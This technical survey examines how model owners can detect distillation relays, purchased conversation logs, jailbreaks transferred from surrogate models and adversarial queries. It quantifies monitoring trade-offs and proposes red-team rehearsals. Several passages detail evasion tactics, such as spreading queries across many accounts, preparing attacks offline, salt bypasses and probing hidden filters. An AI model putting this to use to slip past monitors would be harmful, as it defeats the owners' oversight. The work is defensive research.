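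If a relay's accounts behave just like the users whose requests they forward, the harmless match appears every week, so g is 100%. Under the bound, the detection rate of a detector using only the queries is then no higher than its false-alarm rate. Khilar's 42% is not reassuring here either, because a relay has a steady supply of requests that are both useful and typical of real users.

Real relays may not match ordinary accounts so closely. A relay that mixes several customers' conversations in one account could produce abrupt changes of topic, and one that forwards only the most valuable requests could produce accounts with unusually narrow interests. Khilar didn't simulate relays and calls doing so the most important open experiment.

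A relay still needs accounts, and the owner can examine how someone registers, pays for and connects them. Anthropic found the relays it described, so at least some of its telemetry could detect them.

Another option, proposed by Khilar, is to slow down suspected accounts and watch for work moving elsewhere. In his simulation, the owner chose the weeks for this at random, so the false-alarm rate didn't depend on how ordinary traffic changed. The test caught every simulated campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the suspected group. A relay also has a strong reason to move its work, because its customers are waiting for answers, though nobody has tested this.

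The intervention took twelve weeks per test and slowed down any innocent accounts in the suspected group. A harmless team that shared its work between accounts also triggered it in 82% to 98% of runs.

### Purchased conversations

An attacker can also buy other people's past conversations with the model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg reporting, describes foreign buyers purchasing conversation logs from third-party services whose users had legitimate accounts.

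When an attacker buys conversations that customers have had with the model, the owner's log contains no trace of the attacker. Genuine customers sent every query for their own reasons, before the sale or without knowing about it, so the log would be the same if nobody had sold the conversations. Even a perfect method of linking accounts wouldn't help, because no accounts are colluding. The owner can forbid resale in its contracts with services that use the model, but a service can break that contract without sending any unusual queries.

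Buyers of logs can't choose what customers asked. If 1.48% of conversations are about mathematics, as in WildChat, a buyer who wants 3,000 of them needs a log of about 200,000 conversations. The log also contains only the text customers received. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic now has its models summarise their reasoning instead of showing it in full, so the most valuable training material may be missing from recent logs.

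Khilar's data give a rough idea of how useful such a log is, because WildChat is itself a log of other people's conversations. The hardest campaign to detect used real users' questions and the answers ChatGPT gave them at the time. Training on those 3,000 exchanges, half of them on mathematics, produced the gain of 2.2 points. Anyone can download WildChat and train on the same exchanges without an OpenAI account.

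## How much an attacker must still test on the live system

An attacker can train a surrogate on purchased conversations and prepare a jailbreak on it without querying the live system. How much they must then test on the live system depends on how likely the jailbreak is to transfer. If they have an exact copy, they can test the jailbreak offline as often as they like, but with a poor surrogate they may have to try one prepared attack after another on the live system, where the owner can log every failure.

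Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, call an attack developed entirely on a surrogate model a zero-query attack. Their detector cannot detect one, but they note that such attacks sometimes fail, and an attacker who fails usually has to try again.

### The number of attempts

Suppose each prepared attack succeeds on the live system with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so an attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs

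n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

That is 5 attempts if p is 0.5 and 59 if p is 0.05.

The owner's chance of noticing also depends on c, the share of failed attempts that the monitoring flags. Each attempt can succeed, fail and raise a flag, or fail unnoticed, in which case the attacker tries again. The chance that a success comes before the first flag is

p / (p + (1 − p)c).

The last column of the table assumes that the owner flags 10% of failed attempts.

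| p | Attempts for a 95% chance of success | Chance of succeeding before a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 14 | 71% |
| 0.05 | 59 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 299 | 9% |

A mediocre detector is therefore nearly useless against an attacker with a good copy, but quite useful against one with a bad copy. Even 59 queries are very few compared with the millions in a large extraction campaign, though, and the attacker can send each one from a different account. (Detectors that look for repeated attempts are a subject of the next section.)

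Real attempts are rarely independent. Attacks prepared on the same surrogate tend to succeed or fail together, because they all depend on how closely that surrogate resembles the live model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the surrogate is close enough to give each attack a 10% chance of working, and a 50% chance that none of them will ever work. The average p is still 5%, but 59 attempts now give the attacker only about a 50% chance of success, and more attempts barely raise it. An attacker who understands this will prepare attacks on several surrogates, or switch surrogates after a run of failures.

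Sending the same prompt again can also work, because language models choose their words partly at random. A prompt that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. For the same reason, p can be below 1 even for an attack prepared on an exact copy. But an attacker with an exact copy can run each prompt on it a thousand times and send the live system only one that almost always works.

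### Why attacks transfer

Most research on the causes of transfer concerns image classifiers, where an attack is a small change to a picture that makes the classifier give the wrong label. According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, models trained on similar data rely on the same fragile features. A feature here is any function f that turns a picture x into a number. If the correct label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when it agrees with the label on average:

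E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst possible small change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful but non-robust feature helps a model predict the correct label, but a small, deliberate change to the input can make the feature indicate the wrong one. A faint texture common in photographs of cats might be an example. Training for accuracy rewards a model for using such features. If two models use the same feature, a change that reverses it will fool both.

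Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly so that a classifier put it in a particular wrong class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. A new model trained on it still classified 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Learning from the visible content would have led the model to the wrong classes, so it must have learned from the small alterations. When they trained five kinds of network this way, attacks prepared on the original classifier most often fooled the kinds that had learned most.

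Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that not every attack exploits shared features. He searched for changes that fooled one classifier while ten others, trained on the same pictures, kept giving the right answer. These attacks fooled the original classifier about 99% of the time, but fooled a newly trained one only 0.8% or 1.7% of the time, depending on how he limited the size of the change. Ordinary attacks fooled a new classifier 52.1% and 82.5% of the time under the same two limits.

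Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all attacks come from useful features. They also pointed out that a model trained on Nakkiran's special pictures learned almost nothing about the true classes, which supports the link between transfer and shared features. Their reply seems right, and an attacker who wants an attack to transfer has no reason to use Nakkiran's kind anyway.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a harder objection. It compares models trained by different methods, such as learning from labels and learning by comparing pictures, and finds that attacks hardly transfer from one method to another. If the fragile features were useful simply because of the data, the training method shouldn't matter this much.

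Attacks may also transfer because different models have similar boundaries between labels. A classifier divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one for each label. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports research in which the boundaries of two models were closer to each other, on average, than typical pictures were to either boundary. A change large enough to push a picture across one boundary will therefore often push it across the other. This explains how an attack can transfer, but not why separately trained models have boundaries in nearly the same place.

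Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) offer a reason in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. A network often has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so it stores some of them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Changing one concept then slightly affects others, and an attacker can combine many of these side effects. In small artificial networks, they controlled how the inputs varied together. When the inputs were unrelated, each network arranged its concepts differently and attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time. Strong correlations forced the networks into almost the same arrangement, and transfer rose to 98%. When a network had enough dimensions to keep all the concepts separate, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

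Ilyas and colleagues attribute the weakness to features of the data that are themselves fragile, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be fragile or robust depending on how the network stores it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause the weakness, and their transfer rates come from toy models. Under both theories, attacks should transfer better from a surrogate trained on data similar to the live model's.

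A surrogate doesn't need to resemble the live model internally, as Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show with a short proof. Let one network compute f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w turns this into an output. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the output weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Its output is

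(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

In the proof, the surrogate and the live model give the same output for every input, including inputs an attacker has altered, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. An attack that changes the internal representation directly usually doesn't transfer. Someone using the live system through its normal interface can change only the input, so whether their attack transfers depends on how closely the surrogate's behaviour matches the live model's. A real surrogate matches it only approximately, and the proof doesn't show how quickly transfer declines as the match gets worse.

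### Early results for language models

Nakkiran's 52.1% and 82.5% came from favourable conditions, in which the classifiers had the same design and training pictures. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested 36,000 altered pictures on four commercial image services and found that only some conclusions from laboratory tests held there.

Research on language models has a similar history. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used open models to find seemingly nonsensical strings that made commercial models comply with harmful requests when added to them. Gupta and colleagues report an effect of around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2, measured by a score for how helpful and harmful the answers were.

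Later researchers often failed to get such broad transfer. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) cites *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that transfer is inconsistent, especially to models with extensive safety training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) suggests why. The added text accounted for 63% of the prompt's importance to the surrogate's output but only 35% of its importance to the target's, so the harmful request itself had more weight on the target.

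Two more recent studies still used old targets. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attacks of Zou and colleagues' type worked in 9% of cases on the surrogate, Llama-2, in 17% on GPT-4 and in 7.5% on the small model Phi-2. An attack can therefore do better on the target than on the surrogate. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that a single string prepared on the open model Vicuna-7B succeeded on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 82% of cases, but success rates remained low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. An owner can infer little about a current system from any of these figures.

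### Results on newer models

The largest recent comparison is by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else, such as an email or a web page. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on those models and two others. (Models that can't process images got 2,449.)

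The table gives results for six of the targets. The last column applies the formula for independent attempts, so it is only a rough guide.

| Target | Reruns that succeeded | Attempts for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 6 |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | 35% | 7 |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 30% | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 119 |

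The reruns included attacks that people had originally found on the target model itself, which makes some models look more exposed to transfer than they were. The 2.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 represents about 67 successes. Competitors had originally found 44 of the rerun attacks on that model, and at least half of those worked again. Excluding those 44 attacks brings the success rate below 2%.

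Transfer also depended strongly on which model the attack was found on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks found on Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found the same tendency among open models, where attacks developed on larger models often worked on smaller ones but rarely the other way round. A weak public model may therefore be poorly suited to preparing an attack on a strong live system, even though it is the easiest copy to get.

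These rates come from attacks that competitors wrote by hand against live models, not from attacks prepared offline. The organisers had hidden the models' names, but competitors could adapt what worked on one model for use on another. Attacks calculated on a single surrogate may transfer less well.

A transfer rate also depends on what counts as success. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) tested attacks on models that search for program code and reports success in over 95% of cases, including on closed models. To succeed, however, an attack only had to increase the match between a query and a piece of code by some amount. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested altered pictures on advanced models that accept images, using increasingly strict criteria for success, and many of the success rates were close to zero under the strictest one.

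In the code-search study, attacks with a larger effect on the surrogate generally also had a larger effect on the target. An attacker can therefore prepare hundreds of attacks, rank them offline and send only the best, which will have a higher p than the average for the whole set.

### What raises or lowers the success rate

**How closely the copy matches.** Angell and colleagues studied 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. To measure how similar two models were, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly to it. The similarity score is the number of prompts that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either list. If the models agree on 50 of the 100 for every prompt, the score is 50 / 150, or about 0.33. The score doesn't change if one model's representation is a rotated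 version of the other's, and the same is true of transfer in Gupta and colleagues' proof.

They then tried each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times on each model. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good guide to whether it would work on the other. For less similar pairs, it was sometimes a good guide and sometimes a poor one.

Angell and colleagues distilled Gemma-2 27B into Qwen-2.5 14B by training Qwen on Gemma's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. This raised the two models' similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks prepared on the distilled Qwen worked better on Gemma than those prepared on the original Qwen. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. A filter for harmful requests would have had nothing to flag during training, because the instructions were all harmless. Most of the increase in similarity came early in training,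 which suggests that far fewer answers could have achieved much of it. Distillation helped little when the two models came from the same family, perhaps because they were already so alike.

**Shared origins.** Gupta and colleagues prepared jailbreaks on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign that they were higher on models that shared an underlying language model with those used to prepare the jailbreaks. An owner who has adapted a published model should therefore expect attacks prepared on the published version to work unusually well on the adapted one.

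The choice of surrogate can matter even when none of the candidates is related to the target. *SALSA* (2026) found that an earlier attack's success on GPT-4o depended heavily on which open models had supplied its training examples.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball and Hasrati (2025) found that how well adversarial suffixes transferred between models was related to how strongly the request on its own activates the model's internal signal for refusing, and to how far the suffix pushes the model away from refusing. An average transfer rate for a live system can therefore hide large differences between kinds of harmful request.

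**Updates to the live model.** An attacker's copy becomes outdated when the owner releases a new model. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this difference could come from attacks that people had originally found on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers kept up to nine of these for each of 41 tasks, or at most 369. Even if all 369 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the remaining attacks succeeded on it at least 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% on Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model was therefore harder to attack, although a change of generation is much bigger than a routine update.

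**Filters that the copy lacks.** Suppose half of the prepared attacks would work on the live model alone, but a separate filter blocks 90% of those. Then p falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the attacker needs 59 attempts instead of 5. Angell and colleagues recommend such filters because refusals trained into a model remain vulnerable to attacks prepared on a distilled copy. A hidden second check like the one Apple planned has a similar effect. The attacker can try to imitate the filter too, but any queries they send to learn how it behaves leave more records.

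### Measuring one's own exposure

None of the published rates tells an owner the value of p for their own system. To estimate it, the owner can do what an attacker would do, preparing attacks on an internal surrogate and trying them on the current live system. The surrogate should be something an attacker could plausibly have:

- the published model from which the owner developed the live one, if there is one
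- a model distilled from the live system's answers, with perhaps 1,000 queries in one test and 10,000 in another
- the strongest unrelated model that anyone can download
- an earlier version of the live model, in case somebody has stolen it.

The attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B show that testing only with weak public models would give false reassurance. Dziemian and colleagues also offer to run their full set of attacks on request, which would add attacks that people found on stronger models.

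The owner should run the tests on the complete live system, including its filters, and then on the model alone. The difference shows how much of the protection comes from the filters. The owner should also try each attack several times and record both the average and the best result. Angell and colleagues warn that weak automated judges often count harmless answers as successful jailbreaks, so somebody should check a sample by hand.

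If 15 of 300 attacks succeed, the estimated success rate p is 5%, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 3% to 8%. An attacker with a similar surrogate would need between 36 and 99 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If every attack fails, the owner can be 95% confident that p is below 5% after 59 attempts and below 1% after 299. These figures assume that the attacks are independent, but 300 attacks prepared on one surrogate with one method are not.

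The same exercise can also estimate c, the share of a real attacker's failures that the monitoring team would flag. If the owner doesn't warn the team, the estimate is the share of failed test attacks that it flags. With p at 5% and c at 2%, the attacker has a 72% chance of succeeding before the first flag. Raising c to 10% would reduce that to 34%.

The owner needs to repeat all of this at each release, because a new model or a changed filter can raise or lower p. Rerunning the old attacks shows whether the release has fixed known weaknesses. But if the owner has trained the new model to resist those attacks, their success rate will fall even if the model is just as vulnerable to others. Each round therefore also needs newly prepared attacks.

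An owner who worries that the model's weights could be stolen can also run the test with the current weights as the surrogate. Only the filters and the rest of the live system could then stop an attack that works on the weights. If nearly every such attack also works on the live system, a thief would have little need to test attacks there.

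## Detecting the finished attack when it is used

The model's owner can expose an attacker who needs many attempts on the live system by comparing requests. If the attacker's first request works, the owner can catch the attack only by recognising it from that request alone or by noticing what happens after the model answers.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Stateful detection suits the search for an attack on an image classifier even better than it suits extraction, because such a search consists of many slightly different versions of one picture. The detector built by Chen and colleagues handles each new picture in four steps:

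1. An encoder turns the picture into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector compares this list with those it has stored for the account's earlier pictures, and averages the distances to the 50 nearest.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the owner can close the account.
4. If not, the detector stores the new list for later comparisons.

Comparing the pixels directly would be simpler, but a small rotation or shift changes many pixels at once. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on pairs of pictures. If a and b are the encodings of two versions of the same picture, the training penalty is ‖a − b‖². If they are encodings of different pictures, the penalty is

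max(0, m² − ‖a − b‖²),

which disappears once they are at least a distance m apart. The threshold allowed a false alarm on 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, if someone sent them in random order.

The table shows four of the attacks they tried. The last two columns give averages for each successful attack.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the best change from many nearby pictures | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
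| Moving step by step along the boundary between two labels | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| The first attack, with each query disguised | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Training a surrogate around one picture | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The detector clears its store after each alarm and needs 50 stored queries before it can check a new one, so it can raise at most one alarm every 51 queries. It raised alarms about that often against the first two attacks. The attack in the third row used a neural network to redraw each picture so that it looked different but would probably get the same label. When Chen and colleagues compared pixels instead of encodings, this attack set off only 12 alarms.

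In the fourth attack, the attacker sends widely spaced variations of one picture to the live model, trains a surrogate on the answers, and prepares the attack offline on that surrogate. This attack succeeded least often but also triggered the fewest alarms.

If the owner closes an account at every alarm, the attacker needs roughly one account per alarm. The detector makes the attack harder, but it doesn't stop someone who can get enough accounts. An attacker with 295 accounts could send 50 queries from each, which in total is enough for an average boundary attack, and never set off an alarm. An attacker with one account could wait for old queries to expire. Chen and colleagues estimate that if the owner stores queries for 100 hours, avoiding all 97 alarms in the third row would take over a year, even for someone who knew when each alarm was about to fire.

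None of this works against a finished attack, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Even an attacker who needs several tries may stay below the minimum. If each prepared attack has a 5% chance of working, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the first 50 works.

For such attacks, they instead recommend training the classifier on attacks prepared on several other models. In their test, this cut the success rate of one kind of transferred attack from 73.8% to 14.4%. That is close to the retrained classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures, which had nearly doubled from 7.8% to 14.6%. The training also doesn't detect attacks, so the owner gets no alarm when one fails.

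### The trade-off with false alarms

Later detectors compare queries from all accounts. Blacklight, for example, rounds the pixel values, cuts the picture into strips, and hashes each strip. It raises an alarm if many hashes match those of an earlier picture. Opening more accounts no longer helps the attacker, but the detector compares far more harmless pictures, so it has more chances to match two of them by mistake.

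Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that detection and false alarms limit each other. Their simplest case has a detector that rounds each of a picture's n values to the nearest whole number and flags a picture if the result matches an earlier one. Rounding divides the space of pictures into cells, and each natural picture normally has a cell to itself. The false-alarm rate f is the chance that a natural picture strays out of its own cell. The attacker adds random noise to a picture, and s is the chance that noise of that size would leave a picture at the centre of a cell inside it. Their proof then gives a detection rate d of at most

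d ≤ 1 − (1 − s)(1 − f).

With 100 values and noise whose standard deviation is a tenth of a cell, s is over 99.9%, so the formula hardly limits detection. If the attacker doubles the noise, s falls to 29%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate then can't exceed about 29% either. Wider cells would catch more of the attacker's queries, but natural pictures would share cells more often. (The final formula that Hooda and colleagues print is looser than this step of their proof, and for a picture with many values it allows a detection rate of almost 100%.)

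They also prove a general version for encoders that preserve distances reasonably well. If M is the average distance between two natural pictures and K ≥ 1 measures how unevenly the encoder stretches distances, the detection rate is at most the probability that

length of the attacker's noise ≤ K × M / (1 − f).

This bound is too weak to help an owner choose a threshold. It restricts detection only when the noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures, and lowering f from 1% to zero changes the right-hand side by just 1%. In more informative experiments, Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar detector on a million pictures sampled from each of two collections. A higher detection rate always came with more false alarms, and larger noise made the trade-off worse.

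*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) improves the trade-off by adding a second test. After collecting at least 15 similar pictures, the detector checks how the classifier's confidence in the first picture's label changes from one query to the next. During an attack the confidence drifts, because the attacker bases each query on earlier answers. Stills from a security camera are just as similar, but the confidence should vary without a pattern. A standard statistical test for correlation between successive values separates the two cases.

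On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, Lee and colleagues report an average detection rate of 100% over five attacks, compared with 91% for Blacklight at its default settings. Of the queries their detector flagged, 6% were harmless, compared with 42% for Blacklight. This percentage depends on how common attacks are, and they were common in the test. The 6% corresponds to a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless queries that were flagged, of between 0.05% and 0.9%. The range is wide because the paper leaves unclear whether each test stream contained one attack or twenty.

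The second test lets an owner flag less similar pictures without flagging too many camera stills, which makes it harder for an attacker to disguise queries. The test doesn't help detect a finished attack. Detection on ImageNet took 45 queries on average, and Lee and colleagues tested only attacks that search on the live system. An attacker whose prepared attacks each work 20% of the time needs about 14 attempts for a 95% chance of success, one fewer than the minimum number of queries the detector needs.

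### Judging a single input

A detector that examines each input separately needs no record of earlier inputs, so it could catch an attack on its first use. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows why researchers should distrust most claims to have built such a detector.

Suppose a detector can either label a picture or reject it. It is robust at distance ε if it labels the original picture x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects anything. Given a picture z that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x, the classifier works as follows:

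1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all pictures within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and use that picture's label.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and at that distance every label the detector gives is correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at distance ε/2.

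Nobody could run this classifier, because the search would take far too long. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites growing evidence that data limits the robustness of classifiers more than computing power does. So a claim to have a very robust detector should be as surprising as a claim to have a classifier equally robust at half the distance.

For example, a CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value would imply a classifier with the same accuracy against changes of up to 4/255. The best comparable classifier that Tramèr cites reached about 79%. He applied the same check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. By then, researchers including Tramèr had completely broken many of these detectors.

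An owner can use this check on a supplier's figures when the supplier claims that a detector withstands every change within a given distance, including changes by an attacker who knows the detector. A detector that fails this standard may still catch attacks by people who have never seen it. An attacker who worked only on a copy of the model may never have seen the detector, which is a reason to keep the detector off any device or server where people can download the model. The check is harder to apply to prompts, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while rewriting all of it may leave the meaning the same.

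### Nine real alerts among ten thousand

Chen and colleagues' false-alarm rate of 0.1% is low for this area of research. They note that some other work accepts about 5%. Even 0.1% can be too high on a large service.

Take a service that receives 10 million requests a day, 10 of which are attacks. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces

10 × 0.9 = 9 real alerts

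9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

Fewer than one alert in a thousand is real. If an analyst needs five minutes per alert, checking a day's alerts takes about 830 hours, a full day's work for more than 100 people. To have only one false alert for each real one, the owner would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million.

The detector could still be worth running. If it blocks what it flags, it stops nine of the ten attacks and inconveniences 10,000 customers, which many owners would accept. But blocking doesn't identify the attacker, who also finds out that the attempt failed.

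A second detector can reduce the number of alerts. If it has the same rates and its errors are unrelated to the first's, about eight real alerts and ten false ones remain. In practice, the two detectors often make the same errors. A security researcher's question about malware may set off both for the same reason.

The owner can also count alerts by account. If a million accounts each send ten requests in a day and the false alerts fall at random, about 50 accounts will have two or more, and probably none will have three. An account with three alerts would then be worth an analyst's time, although some customers will regularly reach that number because of the work they do. An attacker who succeeds on the first attempt triggers at most one alert, so this method helps the owner only when the attacker's copy is poor.

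### Differences between the live system and the copy

An attacker working offline can test only against what they have, so the owner can add something to the live system that no copy of the model includes.

One option is to check the same input with an undisclosed second model. Apple planned such a check for NeuralHash but never put it into service. Chen and colleagues kept their encoder secret for the same reason, so that an attacker couldn't calculate which changes would fool it. The attacker could learn about it only by watching which accounts the owner closed. They calculate that this reveals about 5.6 bits per account, and expect that an attacker would need thousands of fake accounts to exploit it. They support this with an argument rather than an experiment, and never gave an attacker the encoder to measure how much the secrecy helped. Thousands of accounts are also less of an obstacle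 now than in 2019, since the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 used roughly 24,000.

Two of MITRE's case studies show how outsiders can learn a hidden model's behavior from its outputs. In one, researchers found that Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into message headers. They sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores, and used an offline proxy model to find words that raised or lowered them. In the other, researchers scanned malware and harmless files with a Kaspersky product whose detection model ran in the cloud. They trained a proxy on the verdicts and altered malware until the proxy no longer detected it. Most of the altered files also evaded Kaspersky's model.

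In both cases the attackers never had the hidden model, but the system gave them its answers. A secret check is safer if it doesn't reveal its verdict immediately. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting before closing accounts, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the alarm. But the delay gives a successful attacker more time, so it suits suspicious searches better than requests that could do immediate harm.

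Reused prompt injections succeeded less often on Gemini 3 Pro than on its predecessor, which suggests that changing the live model can also make a copy outdated.

An easier change is to add secret randomness to the detector. Blacklight can mix a secret random number, called a salt, into its calculations. Lee and colleagues used the published design to get past it anyway. They changed one pixel in each strip of the picture by a full rounding step, so the new strips differed from the old ones whatever the salt was. Their own detector makes the rounding itself random. In their tests, an attack that probes the detector to learn how much noise it needs to avoid detection had to add so much that it failed.

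The third option is to check the consequences of an answer. MITRE describes an attack on MathGPT, an application that had a language model write Python code for mathematics problems and then ran the code. With crafted prompts, an attacker got it to reveal the API key for the model and later to run a program that never ended, which made the application hang. A time limit would have stopped the program, and denying the code access to the key would have kept the key secret, however the attacker worded or prepared the prompts.

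A fraud case in the same catalogue gives weaker evidence. A man applied for unemployment payments in California with stolen identities, forged licences and photographs of himself in wigs. The automated face check matched some of the photographs to the forged licences. The state approved dozens of at least 180 fraudulent claims, and he received at least $3.4 million. Most of the claims apparently failed, but the record doesn't show whether the face match or a later check stopped them.

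Such checks work when the model's answer triggers something the owner can observe or delay, such as a payment, an email or a program. If the answer is a set of dangerous instructions, the person who asked will carry them out somewhere else.

### Rehearsing the attack

The red-team exercise in *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* is a good pattern for testing the whole system, because the team both took the model and used what it had prepared offline. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the team aimed to disrupt an internal Azure service. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* probably describes the same exercise. In that account, the team started with valid credentials, and the model decided which physical hardware would run each container or virtual machine that employees requested through a web portal.

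The left column of the table follows MITRE's account. The other columns list suggestions for what an owner could record in a similar rehearsal and find out from it.

| What the team did | What to record | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Gathered information about the model | Visits to internal documentation; most outside research leaves no record | Which published details helped the team |
| Entered the network with a valid account | Login time, device and network address | Whether anyone questioned the login |
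| Found the model file and training data | Searches, and every file the account opened | Whether the account needed that access |
| Copied them out | Amount, destination and duration of the transfer | Whether a limit or alarm applied |
| Prepared the attack offline | Nothing on the owner's side; the team keeps its own diary | How long the work took, and on what hardware |
| Checked it through an exposed interface | The complete input and output, the account, and the versions of the model and filters | Whether the check set off an alarm |
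| Repeated it to cause the effect | The same, plus the effect on the service | How long the owner took to notice |

The team's diary shows the owner which requests in the log belonged to the attack. Without it, the owner would struggle to learn from a rehearsal that set off no alarms, because nobody would know where in the log to look.

Because the team submitted the same inputs twice, an investigator could have traced the second use back to the first. If the owner stores an encoding of each request, an investigator who has found the attack can search for near-copies and may find the earlier check, which may have come from a different account. A single earlier match is far too weak to justify an alarm, but it can be very useful once the attack has been found. The team can test whether the owner keeps the records long enough by leaving several weeks between the check and the attack.

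At least one rehearsal should begin with a published model or a surrogate instead of stolen weights. There is then no login or file transfer to record, which removes most of an ordinary security team's chances to notice the attack. The monitoring team shouldn't know the date in advance.

If the live system uses cameras or other sensors, the owner should also store their recordings. In a MITRE case study on face identification, the red team used the service's interface to find out which people the model could recognise. It then built a proxy model from public data, optimised a pattern on it, and printed the pattern. The finished attack reached the live model through a camera, so the interface's query log might contain only the earlier queries.

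A few successful rehearsals are weak evidence of a high detection rate. If the owner detects three out of three rehearsed attacks, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, since 0.37³ is about 0.05.

### When the live system is not involved

When an attacker does harm with the copy itself, only people other than the model's owner can supply evidence. A victim may have the malware, fraudulent messages and network records. A hosting company may have the account and payment details for a rented machine, and a complaint about that machine gives it a reason to check them. Investigators who seize a computer may find the weights, prompts and outputs together.

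Most of what a victim receives doesn't show which model produced it. If someone writes malware with a local model and sends only the finished program, the victim has an ordinary malicious program. Malware that calls a model while it runs gives investigators more to find, because the program may contain prompts, the model's name, and the address it contacts.

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which looked like the first ransomware built this way. The program contained fixed prompts for OpenAI's published model gpt-oss-20b, which returned scripts to search, copy and encrypt files. It ran the model through Ollama, software for running models on one's own machines, so OpenAI would have had no record of the prompts.

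PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. The researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, where ESET found it. PromptLock shows that such malware is possible, but it is not evidence that criminals were using it.

The model could also run on a server outside the victim's network. ESET pointed out that an attacker could connect the infected network to such a server instead of downloading the large model file. The victim might then have a record of the connection, and the server's host might have a record of the customer.

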